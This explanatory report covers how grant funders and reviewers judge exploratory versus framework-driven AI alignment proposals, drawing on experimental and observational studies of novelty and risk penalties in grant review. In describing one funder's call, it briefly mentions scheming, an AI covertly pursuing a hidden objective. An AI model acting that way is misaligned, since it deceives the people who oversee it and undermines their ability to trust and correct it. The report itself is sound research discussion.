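# How funders and reviewers treat exploratory and framework-driven alignment proposals

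## What exploratory and framework-driven proposals are, and how they get judged

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than the people who oversee it. In experimental alignment research, people train models, try to provoke bad behaviour and measure what happens. Other alignment research is theoretical or a matter of judgement, and concerns what it means for a system to be aligned and how anyone could achieve or measure that. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls this conceptual alignment research. He separates it from empirical research, meaning experiments for a given notion of the target, and from direct alignment work, the engineering that makes a particular system better aligned. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual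 Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, had already split the field in two along similar lines.

Grants from foundations, government programmes and small specialist funds support much of the conceptual work. One of these funders, Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI safety work since 2015, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its calls and grants from before that date carry the old name.

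### Two ways of asking for money

An exploratory proposal is a request to fund work whose question, concepts or method are still being developed, so the applicant cannot specify the results in advance. A framework-driven proposal derives its questions and expected results from a stated theory, agenda or method.

A hypothetical mathematician wants a year's salary to find the right definition of a "goal" for a learning system. Many worries about AI depend on the idea that a trained model can have goals, but it is unclear whether the word should refer to something inside the network, a pattern in its behaviour, or a shorthand that helps an observer predict it. She has a few partial definitions and a counterexample to each. She cannot say which will survive, and she may conclude that the concept is flawed and people should stop using it. Her project belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical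 and philosophical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making that some people pursue as a basis for alignment.

Suppose a team works on debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. The team wants to prove that the honest side can always win as long as the judge's error rate stays within a stated limit. Its proposal includes the theorem, two lemmas needed to prove it, and a weaker result to fall back on if the second lemma fails. This work is also theoretical, but a reviewer can tell in a year whether the team did what it promised, so a proposal can be conceptual without being exploratory.

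Haufe (2013), in *Why do funding agencies favor hypothesis testing?*, argues roughly that exploratory research struggles for money across science because funders have little sense of how to recognise good exploratory work, while research that tests a hypothesis is relatively easy to assess. Haufe's main case is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US funder of medical research. Case Western Reserve University's *Philosophy faculty member examines hypothesis vs exploratory funding divide* quotes NIH advice to applicants that a strong application is "driven by a strong, solid hypothesis with clear research objectives". This is evidence of what the agency tells applicants to write, but not of whether reviewers turned down exploratory work of equal merit. Biomedical research is also quite different from alignment theory. For both reasons, it would be premature to treat the NIH case as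 confirmation that the same thing happens in alignment.

This is slightly odd, because grants are meant for open-ended work. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, compare grants with contracts and prizes. A contract needs a deliverable the buyer can describe, and a prize needs a winning condition the sponsor can define in advance. Grants suit work where nobody can specify the solution ahead of time and the benefits will spread well beyond whoever did it. Their best example is a US National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity", which Ronald Rivest used to develop, with two colleagues, the RSA system for encrypting messages, although nobody had asked for an encryption system.

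### What "exploratory" does not mean

Funders and applicants often use the word loosely, for anything unusual or speculative. Four neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from it.

Novelty is the one that matters most for interpreting the evidence, because most experimental work on grant review measures reactions to it. These experiments test for a novelty penalty, meaning a lower score for departing from existing work when quality is held equal. Two Harvard experiments are the usual reference. Exploratory work isn't always novel, though. Philosophers have long argued about what a goal is, and the mathematician might spend her year on ideas that decision theorists already had. The debate team could specify every result and still have a novel proposal if it imported a proof technique that nobody in the field had tried. Evidence of a novelty penalty therefore applies to exploratory proposals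 only to the extent that they also look unfamiliar.

A proposal's risk is even more clearly separate from whether it is exploratory. A team might spend its whole grant trying to prove one theorem that it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being true. It can specify the result exactly but probably won't get it. Someone who asks for three months to read a language model's transcripts and see which kinds of rule-breaking recur will almost certainly find something, but can't say in advance what it will be.

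Work can also be early-stage when its question is already settled. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. The question is clear, but the researcher lacks a dataset, a partner in the news business and an agreed measure of success, and might spend the first year getting them. The missing measure does make the project slightly exploratory. Conversely, a ten-year-old research programme can become exploratory again when its central concept stops working.

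Reviewers also consider agenda fit, which is how well a proposal matches the funder's priorities, whatever framework the applicant uses. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. In the discussion under *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a commenter objected that the list had little room for work on training systems by debate and similar methods, although it did invite tests of whether such methods hold up against a hostile model. The invented debate team would have fit the list awkwardly, even with a worked-out framework. The mathematician could have pointed to a listed area, "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", but Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar there and advised applicants with a choice to go elsewhere.

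### From call to renewal

A full grant process consists of a call, a short application, screening, expert scores, a panel, an award, reporting and renewal, though few funders use every step. An unfinished idea can fail at any step, for different reasons.

Some people read the call for proposals and never apply. Azoulay and Li distinguish funders who set priorities themselves and then invite applications from funders who let applicants propose what they like. They think the first approach makes sense when the funder can specify the output it wants, and the second when it wants the most promising research but lacks the information to identify it. Open Philanthropy's call was mostly of the first kind, with some money for work outside its list. It also invited "new moonshots", entirely new agendas for aligning systems far beyond human ability, again with a high bar. Even these applicants had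 to be clear about how their agenda would avoid or reduce scheming, which is when an AI covertly pursues a hidden objective of its own. They therefore needed a theory of change, an account of how the work would lead to the outcome the funder wants. The mathematician has a rough one, which is that people cannot check a system for bad goals until they know what a goal is. But she may not be able to connect that to scheming without making things up, so she may not apply, or she may present her confusion as a plan.

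The short application for that call was a 300-word expression of interest, with an answer expected within two weeks. Three hundred words is enough to state a theorem and sketch its proof, but it is hard to convince a stranger in that space that a familiar word hides a problem. The short form does let an applicant with half an idea spend an afternoon on it instead of a month. Open Philanthropy urged people to have a low bar for submitting, and some applicants were told to "revise and resubmit".

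In screening, a small staff decides which proposals deserve a closer look. These staff have little time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that millions of dollars go unspent for another year because there are too few people to investigate grants. Evaluators under that pressure have good reason to prefer applications they can understand without further explanation. But *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes it as a common misconception that the job is only to accept or reject proposals, since a grantmaker can also give feedback and help reshape a proposal into a better one. That conversation may help an exploratory applicant more than the written application does, if she gets that far.

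In the traditional system, experts then read the full proposal and score it. Azoulay and Li report a study of NIH review in which scientists favoured applicants from their own fields but were also substantially better informed about them. A half-formed question may not belong to any field, so it may have no reviewers who favour it or know it well. Trattner and LaRosa note that AI can now write polished applications for anyone, so panels learn less from polish and may rely more on preliminary data, established collaborations and a record of delivery. A framework-driven team tends to have these already, because earlier grants paid for them.

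Scores then go to a panel, which usually averages them. Suppose three reviewers give the mathematician 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and each give the debate team 7.5. She averages 7 and loses, although two of the three would have put her first. Azoulay and Li conjecture that averaging "could plausibly" favour conventional projects in this way. Some funders have tried other rules. A golden ticket lets a single reviewer have one proposal funded whatever the rest think, and a partial lottery draws lots among proposals that reviewers judge fundable but cannot rank reliably. Still, in NIH data that Azoulay and Li cite, expert scores predicted later research output better than publication counts and similar metrics alone.

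Many alignment grants skip the last two steps. For small grants, Open Philanthropy expected to need only a written plan and a short video call, and to decide roughly two months after receiving the full proposal. One or two staff members can therefore make the decision without scores or panels.

An award comes with terms, such as a length, a budget and perhaps milestones. Milestones are harmless to the debate team, but one like "a draft definition by month six" can push the mathematician to produce a definition instead of finding out whether a good one exists. Reporting raises the same difficulty, unless the funder has agreed what would count as success. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, which covers a programme of regranting (giving chosen individuals a budget to award at their own discretion), gives the example of a project for which success meant finding out whether a research agenda was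 viable, with no major results expected.

Renewal is the last point at which a funder can turn a project down. It also allows staged funding, in which a funder makes a small first award and decides on a larger one after seeing some early work. Azoulay and Li warn that the prospect of renewal shapes research from the start. If a funder counts publications, scientists have reason to choose questions that will produce some before the renewal decision.

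### The two errors

A funder can make the mistake of backing a project that fails or rejecting one that would have proved valuable. The second mistake is a premature rejection when it is made before enough work has been done to judge the project. Gillies (2006), in *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing*, argues that official research reviews consider only the first mistake and that the second is far worse. Gillies imagines four approaches to one problem, of which only the third will succeed. If few researchers work on the third, a committee drawn at random from the field will consist mostly of people committed to the other three, and it could easily cut the third's funding. All the spending on the problem would then be wasted, whereas funding a fifth hopeless approach would have cost only a little more.

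Gillies cites Gottlob Frege, whose 1879 booklet founded modern logic but got five dismissive reviews out of six, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands. The clinic's death rate fell from about 10% to 1.27%, yet most of the medical profession ignored Semmelweis for years. But Gillies picked these cases knowing how they came out, and he grants that people who reject their field's consensus are usually cranks. In both cases, experts also misjudged completed work, while a reviewer of an exploratory proposal has much less to go on.

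To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 5 of 100 exploratory proposals are valuable. A lenient process passes 60% of the valuable ones and 10% of the rest, while a strict process passes 30% and 3%.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable proposals funded (of 5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Poor proposals funded (of 95) | 9.5 | 2.85 |
| Share of grants that are good | 24% | 34% |
| Share of valuable ideas lost | 40% | 70% |

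Strict review raises the share of grants that go to valuable ideas, but it rejects more than two thirds of the valuable ideas submitted. In general, if *p* is the share of applications with valuable ideas, *s* is the rate at which those applications pass and *f* is the rate at which the others pass, the share of grants that go to valuable ideas is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), and the share of valuable ideas rejected is 1 − *s*.

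The better process depends on what the funder is short of. The strict process makes about 8 fewer grants and misses 1.5 valuable projects, so the lenient one is better if a valuable project is worth more than about 5.4 times the cost of a grant, assuming the saved money has no other use. If the funder could attract 287 applications of the same quality instead of 100, the strict process would spend as much as the lenient one does now and find 4.3 valuable projects instead of 3. Strictness therefore suits a funder with many applicants and little money. A funder with unspent money is closer to the opposite case, and reading 287 applications would use up staff time it is short of.

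The funder is most likely to notice the improvement from 24% to 34%, because it has files on the grants it made, though with four grants to look at instead of twelve, even that could be luck. To work out 1 − *s*, it would need to know what became of the proposals it refused, and Azoulay and Li observe that funders do not routinely collect this information. Asking applicants would only partly help, since rejected ideas are often not pursued. Trattner and LaRosa cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose nearly identical scores fell just above or below a funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below, partly because those below applied less often. The study did not single out exploratory work, but it gives a reason to think that a refusal tends to have lasting effects.

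### Why alignment grants teach funders so little

Most of science eventually produces results that someone can check, but these are harder for alignment funders to get. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts alignment with research on making AI more capable, where a team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, adjusts it and repeats. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. They therefore rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results.

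Their main subject is research by AI agents, but their argument also covers human researchers. They say that steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions, which is roughly what grantmakers do, are tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their evidence for the systematic flaws comes from the history of science, such as the long acceptance of the luminiferous aether in physics, and not from alignment funders' decisions. The argument still weakens Gillies's claim that a bad grant costs only money, because a grant does harm if it funds mistaken alignment theory that persuades people a dangerous system is safe.

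Conceptual work gets the weakest feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. For some research, they check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. For conceptual research, they mostly have to think about it, and he considers humanity's record at that much poorer. By his scheme, the debate team's theorem is normal science, since mathematicians can check the proof. Whether the theorem matters for real AI systems is a conceptual question, and the proof doesn't help the funder answer it. The mathematician is in a harder position, because she can prove things about her definition of a goal but can't prove that it is the right definition.

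The feedback can also conflict. According to *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers use "AI alignment" for several distinct ideals, and a realistic intervention can advance one while setting back another. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same final report and disagree about whether the project helped, without either being mistaken.

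Coefficient Giving acknowledges that philanthropy has nothing equivalent to a company closing because it loses money. When the aim is to reduce the chance of catastrophe, the organisation finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Intermediate goals are easier to set for a framework-driven project, which comes with a list of them. A funder also cannot easily check its blind spots against an outside overview of the field. Arb Research compiled one with Coefficient Giving's funding and tried to include early-stage work that is hard to understand from outside, but admitted that it mostly captured things "you can write a paper on already".

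## Two Harvard experiments on how reviewers score novel proposals

Funders rarely know what became of the ideas they turned down, so the best evidence on how reviewers treat unfamiliar proposals comes from experiments that researchers built into real grant competitions. Eva Guinan and Karim Lakhani of Harvard worked on both experiments covered here. Both were in medicine, and only the earlier one measured novelty.

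### Scoring 150 proposals blind

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with the administrators of a US medical school that was about to offer seed grants for research on hormone-related disease. The university's president emailed an open call for hypotheses and approaches rather than full research plans. Submissions averaged about six pages, each had a single author, and the best twelve won $2,500 each. A later round offered $1 million in seed grants.

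The call drew 150 proposals. The researchers invited 180 of the school's most published faculty to review them, and 142 agreed. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third had only co-authored with someone who had, and a third had done neither. Each reviewer got a random batch of 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. They gave each proposal one score, from 1 to 10, for its impact on "disease care, patients, or research."

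A librarian then gave each proposal keywords from the 26,579 medical terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, contains 66 pairs of keywords. The researchers looked up every pair in PubMed, the library's database of some 21 million articles, and calculated the share of pairs that no article had combined. If 6 of the 66 were new, the proposal's raw novelty would be 9%. They then ranked the proposals by this share and used each one's percentile.

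The researchers measured intellectual distance with the same keywords. They represented each proposal as a list with a one for each term it had and a zero for each it lacked, and each reviewer as a list of how many of the reviewer's papers had each term. The cosine of the angle between the two lists, *p*·*e* / (|*p*||*e*|), is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they share no terms. For a proposal with the keywords insulin, gut bacteria and mice, and a reviewer with three papers on insulin and four on the heart, the cosine is 3 / (√3 × 5), or about 0.35. They converted these values to percentiles too.

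Reviewers who knew the topic well were harsher. Scores were 1.1 points higher in the most distant reviewer-proposal pairs than in the closest, or 0.86 points higher once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's general severity. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave 0.37 points more than those who had. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the difference is an effect of closeness, not of experts receiving worse proposals.

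The closest experts' scores also put the proposals in a different order. The researchers ranked all 150 proposals twice, once by the group's average score and once by the score of each proposal's single closest reviewer. A proposal's position differed by 31.8 places on average between the two rankings. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places, so these two agreed only loosely. Harshness alone cannot explain the difference, since taking one point off every score would leave the order unchanged. Some of the difference must be noise, because one person's score is less stable than an average of fourteen. But when the researchers tried to remove the noise from the experts' scores, the rankings moved further apart, though only among the high-quality proposals. They take this as a sign that close experts notice differences between good proposals that other reviewers miss.

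The result on novelty is less secure. With other features held equal, a straight-line estimate put the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel (standard error 0.64), but a straight line fits the pattern poorly. Scores rose with novelty at the low end, so moderately novel proposals did better than barely novel ones, and the most novel fifth accounts for most of the overall drop.

Novelty is a property of the proposal, so the researchers could not assign it at random. They instead adjusted for the author's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as the number of references and whether the proposal had an introduction. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 reviewer-proposal pairs. With about fourteen reviewers per proposal, those pairs cover only around fifty proposals, and all reviewers of a given proposal saw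 the same level of novelty. The estimate may therefore be less certain than its standard error suggests.

With no adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), which is compatible with no penalty. The penalty generally grew as Boudreau and colleagues added controls, which they reasonably find reassuring, because a hidden weakness in the novel proposals should have made it shrink. But a funder who sorted the proposals by average score would hardly have noticed novel ones doing worse.

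### Misunderstanding or a fair discount

Boudreau and colleagues explain both results by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited knowledge and attention judge by shortcuts. They argue that experts give lower scores because they see many faults that non-experts miss, while anyone can see a proposal's merits. They also argue that when a proposal goes beyond what anybody knows, experts misjudge it because they rely on an understanding of the field that no longer applies.

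The researchers also tested whether self-interest could explain the results. Reviewers protecting their own research should be hardest on highly novel proposals close to it, but the researchers found no such pattern, and no difference by seniority or gender. They also considered whether distance and novelty merely make scores noisier. Noise should widen the spread of scores without changing the average, but they found that the average changed while the spread stayed the same.

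A simpler explanation of the novelty result is that highly novel ideas fail more often and reviewers are right to mark them down. Boudreau and colleagues concede that their tests can't rule this out. They reply that novel projects should have more variable outcomes, so if scores reflected true prospects, scores for novel proposals should have varied more too. This isn't convincing, because reviewers can agree about how uncertain a project is. If every reviewer thinks a proposal has a one-in-ten chance of a huge success, they can all give it the same middling score.

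The experiment collected no outcomes, so it cannot show whether the reviewers were wrong. To find out, someone would have to fund proposals regardless of their scores and track the results. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for the quality of a grant proposal, so the reviewers' scores can't be checked against better ones either. An AI system that learned to agree with expert reviewers would presumably learn whatever penalty they apply to novelty, whether or not it is deserved.

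Outcome data from other studies are mixed on whether the discount is fair. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes work on patents in which unusual combinations of technologies earned fewer citations on average, though the number varied more. This supports the view that the discount is fair. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan) found that citations also varied more for novel scientific papers, but these papers took longer to gain recognition and drew their extra citations from other fields. Reviewers within a field could easily undervalue such work. Published papers overstate how well projects turn out, because many failed projects never produce one.

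### When reviewers see each other's scores

Reviewers often learn what their colleagues think before a decision. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects scores in two more medical competitions. The 2017 competition drew 47 proposals of up to three pages for using computation on a health problem, with prizes of $500 or $1,000. The 2018 competition drew 50 proposals on microbes in the human body, and five winners got up to $50,000 each. In total, 369 reviewers gave 761 scores.

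Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own score. In the 2017 experiment, the range always lay above or below the reviewer's score. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers picked it at random from 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, so it sometimes agreed with the reviewer's score. A small comparison group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

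The table gives the average change in points, relative to reviewers who saw a range that included their own score.

| Scores compared | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle of the scale only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middle only, same reviewer across several proposals | −0.91 | +0.51 |

Low scores influenced reviewers more than high ones in every row, and Lane and colleagues conclude that reviewers have a negativity bias. The comparison in the top row is flawed, though, because generous and severe reviewers received different treatments. Someone who had given a very high score could not see a higher range, and someone who had given a very low one could not see a lower range. Reviewers in the middle of the scale could receive either treatment, and for them the simplest comparison shows a gap of only 0.07 points, too small to distinguish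 from chance. The gap is larger when the researchers compare each reviewer with themselves, but that comparison uses fewer scores. Low scores probably do influence reviewers more, but how much more is unclear from these data.

In 2018 the researchers also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. After seeing lower scores, 85% of comments concerned the proposal's merits, such as its design or likely impact, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after scores that agreed. When scores agreed, more reviewers just wrote that they stood by their judgement. Seeing low scores sent reviewers looking for faults, and some of the faults they found were presumably real. For example, one reviewer who had given a 5 saw a range of 1–3 and went down to 3, now objecting that the applicants had not controlled for a major influence on gut bacteria.

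To estimate the effect on which proposals win, the researchers selected 160 cases in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. In those cases, 40 scores fell, 14 rose and 106 did not change. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second. But 160 scores for 72 proposals is only about two per proposal, so the ranking changes easily.

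Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky the proposals were. By a conservative choice they mean one with few weaknesses, as opposed to one with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. In one way this is closer to the situation of exploratory proposals than a measure of novelty would be, because an applicant who is honest about what she doesn't know gives reviewers a list of weaknesses. The hypothetical mathematician's scores were 9, 9 and 3. If her reviewers saw each other's marks and moved by the amounts in the top row, they would end at about 8.2, 8.2 and 3.5. Her average would fall from 7 to 6.6 without anyone having learned anything new about her project. (How a funder should combine such divided scores is a separate problem.)

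### Applicants with a novel past

Studies of real funders have larger samples but less access to the review process. The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" science. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) examined 8,717 applications to the council from 2007 to 2013. They had no access to the proposals or the scores, so they looked at applicants' papers from the previous five years. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave it more weight the less related the journals were. They then identified applicants with at least one paper in the most novel 1% of their field.

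Those applicants were less likely to win a grant, especially if they were early in their careers. The penalty also held among applicants who had a paper in the most cited 1% of their field, so doubts about the quality of their earlier work don't fully explain it. One possible cause is workload. Each panel had 100 to 200 applications to assess in the first stage, and Veugelers and colleagues suspect that members relied on quick signals such as journal prestige and citation counts, which novel work is slow to earn. If so, panels could penalise novelty without reading the novel work, and the penalty need not mean that they misunderstood it.

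After a rejection, some early-career applicants cut back on novel work, which the researchers cautiously interpret as a lesson learned from the rejection. The published version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), replaced "risky" in the title with "novel", which better describes what the study measured. Even so, an applicant whose past work was novel may have submitted a cautious proposal.

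Switzerland's main public funder runs the SINERGIA programme for teams that aim at breakthroughs. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied 255 applications to it from 2008 to 2012, of which 114 succeeded. Scientists with a recent novel paper were more likely to apply than their Swiss colleagues, so expecting a poor reception did not keep them away. But teams with more such scientists got lower scores and fewer awards. Unlike in the Harvard experiments, the reviewers knew who the applicants were.

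The Swiss study defined novelty more strictly, counting a new combination of journals only if at least twenty later papers reused it within five years. The applicants classified as novel had therefore produced ideas that other scientists later found useful, so their low scores are harder to explain as reviewers fairly marking down ideas that lead nowhere. That explanation is still possible, because a person with one fruitful idea can propose a bad project.

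Results from other countries are more mixed. Veugelers and colleagues cite a French study in which scientists with novel work applied more often but were no more likely to win, which does not show a penalty for novelty. In Japan, according to Ke and colleagues, competitive grants funded more novel work on average than universities' internal money did, but only for high-status scientists. Together with the European result on early careers, this finding suggests that panels tolerate unusual ideas from people they already trust.

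### Evidence against a general novelty penalty

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of journal submissions by a team that included two of the same researchers. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It also used pairs of journals in the reference list, but measured how rare each pair was compared with chance. A manuscript's most unusual pairs determined its novelty and its typical pairs determined its conventionality, so a manuscript could rank high on both.

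The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. They favoured conventionality even more, by 19.9 points, and papers that combined novelty and conventionality generally did best. Outside reviewers were mostly neutral about novelty. Much of the preference for it came from editors, most of all at the biology journal *Cell*, where the most novel papers had an 18-point advantage over the least novel papers with equally favourable reviews.

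Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, which is consistent with what Boudreau and colleagues found. But Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) state in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. This matters for funders because rules that protect proposals with divided scores help novel proposals only if reviewers disagree about them.

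The journal study is missing about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected, and it mostly measured novelty from the published version. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises a study in which journals took longer to process more novel papers, so acceptance isn't the only hurdle. Still, the journal study's results make it hard to maintain that scientists dislike new ideas whenever they review them.

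Teplitskiy and colleagues offer several reasons why grant review might differ from journal review, including a model by Gross and Bergstrom. In the model, an idea is surprising if it would change what scientists believe, so most of them currently think it is wrong. Before the research is done, the applicant has no results to persuade them with, and even unbiased reviewers think the idea is unlikely to be right. Once the results exist, the same reviewers can be persuaded, and they then value the paper more because it surprised them. Such reviewers would reject novel proposals and welcome novel papers without making an error at either stage.

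In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 8,715 education grants that the US National Science Foundation awarded between 1990 and 2020. They measured a proposal's novelty by how much its text differed in meaning from earlier funded proposals in the same division. Novelty had only limited and uneven links with later publications and citations.

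They had no data on rejected proposals, so they could not test directly for a penalty for novelty. If reviewers had held novel proposals to a higher standard, the accepted ones should have been unusually good, but they showed no clear advantage. This is weak evidence against a large undeserved penalty, because citations to novel work come late and are a poor measure of success in education research.

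### What carries over to alignment

None of these studies looked at alignment or compared exploratory with framework-driven proposals. Boudreau's competition called for hypotheses without full plans, so its reviewers saw ideas at an earlier stage than most grant reviewers do. But the competition specified the disease, the applicants knew what a result would look like, and the study didn't record how settled each question was.

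The keyword measure would be hard to reproduce for alignment because it depends on trained librarians, a fixed vocabulary and millions of indexed papers, and alignment has no settled vocabulary. A funder with enough earlier proposals could use Gao and colleagues' method and compare each new proposal's text with them. Either method could miss what is unusual about the mathematician's proposal. She might write about goals, agents and preferences, words that often appear together in the literature, and argue that everyone misuses the word "goals". Her proposal would be classed as conventional, while a routine experiment could be classed as novel because it names a new type of model.

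The finding about close experts is better supported, because the researchers assigned reviewers at random, but in alignment, closeness could raise or lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues hid everyone's identity, whereas the NIH reviewers who favoured their own fields knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee. In agent foundations, the mathematician's field, the few people close to any given proposal could probably guess who wrote it and may have worked with the applicant. They might score it harshly because they see its faults, or generously because they want the line of work to continue.

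In the experiment, more distant reviewers gave proposals higher scores, by up to one point in ten. So if a funder sends the debate team's theorem to specialists and the mathematician's proposal to generalists, because no specialist exists, she may benefit. But the two scores would not be comparable, and hers would be less informative about the project. All of Boudreau's reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, so the study doesn't show how reviewers from a different discipline would score proposals.

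The score-sharing result applies most directly to alignment funders that use panels. They can easily act on it by recording each reviewer's score before reviewers see one another's. A staff member who evaluates proposals alone might react the same way to one sceptical remark from an outside expert, but nobody has tested this.

Gross and Bergstrom's model may carry over best, because it does not depend on medicine or on keywords. In conceptual research, the result is often an argument, and an applicant can produce part of it before she is funded. Working through one of the mathematician's counterexamples gives a reviewer a reason to believe that the familiar concept is flawed, which a description of her plans would not.

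## What happens to risk-takers when their grants come up for renewal

If reviewers turn down unusual ideas mainly because nobody has results yet, they should be more favorable at renewal, when some results exist. NIH reviewers do seem to be more favorable to novel work at renewal, but they aren't to risky work. Scientists who move away from their earlier topics also find it harder to keep their grants than those who don't.

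### A hundred thousand grant cycles at the NIH

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines 103,164 cycles of the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory, from 1980 to 2015. A cycle typically lasts three to five years, after which the scientist can compete for another. The NIH renewed 45% of these cycles. A lab that loses its grant may have to lay people off or close, and many of these scientists pay their own salaries out of grants.

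The NIH does not publish rejected applications or reviewers' scores, so Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred how risky each grant was from the papers that acknowledged it. The table gives their four measures, with the gap in renewal rates, in percentage points, between the least risky tenth and the riskiest tenth. (For disruption, the tenths are of all biomedical papers from the same year.)

| Measure | What counts as risky | Gap | Gap with output held equal |
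|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide spread between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | A paper that later authors cite without citing the work behind it | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Many keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | Many keyword pairs missing from the abstracts of other grants under the same panel that year | 4.0 | 3.0 |

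Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted the gaps in the first column for the scientist's age, degree, citations and earlier funding, the institution's funding, the length of the grant and the panel that reviewed it. But a panel might refuse a renewal simply because the work was poor, so in a second version they also adjusted for the number of papers the scientist had published, the prestige of the journals, and whether any paper had appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

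Risk hurts scientists partly by reducing how much they publish, and the adjustment in this second version removes that harm from the comparison. It can also match scientists of unequal ability. If a scientist with a safe project and one with a risky project have three papers each, the risk-taker is probably more able, because the odds were worse. The researchers report both versions and describe the results as correlations, not as proof that risk causes refusals.

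Three of the gaps shrink when output is equal, two of them by more than half, so the publication record accounts for a good part of the penalty. The extreme-outcomes measure is rather crude, because a grant with more papers tends to have a wider spread and because the measure uses long-run citations, many of which arrived after the panel had decided. The pivoting result is the most relevant to exploratory work. It is also the hardest to attribute to differences in output, since that gap grows when output is equal.

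Azoulay and Greenblatt also checked whether scientists fared better at renewal if they had announced the change of direction in their original proposal. They split the grants by how closely the original abstract matched the scientist's earlier work. Scientists who won a grant for something new and then did it faced about the same penalty as scientists who had proposed something familiar and moved away from it.

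The data exclude grants that produced no papers, so the worst failures are missing and the true penalty may be larger. They also count scientists who never reapplied as having been refused, though the researchers expect that most did reapply because labs depend so heavily on the money.

### Whether the penalty is fair

Panels may have good reason to be wary of researchers who change topic. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes work by Hill and colleagues showing that the impact of new research falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work.

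Azoulay and Greenblatt think the NIH penalty is excessive. They argue that a funder should tolerate more risk when it knows little about a project's potential value, because it can learn more by funding it. They found instead that new investigators faced a larger penalty than established ones. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller one, though there were too few of them to be sure. The penalty for pivoting and standing out was larger on highly novel topics, but the penalty on the other two measures hardly changed. A revised abstract of the NIH renewal study appropriately says only that the penalty "tends to be sharper for more novel research".

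Their other argument is that, among the grants the NIH renewed, riskier ones mostly led to papers that patents cited more often, as we would expect if panels held risky work to a higher standard. But this compares averages, and a few very successful grants could raise the average for risky work even if panels held all grants to the same standard. To show that the standard for risky work was too high, someone would need to know how the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal would have done if renewed.

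Novelty helped a grant's chances of renewal about as much as risk hurt them. The NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers combined keywords that nobody had combined until the last few years. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's model, since some results are in by the time a grant comes up for renewal. Because novelty and risk had opposite effects, there is also reason not to treat the Harvard findings on novelty at first review as findings about risk.

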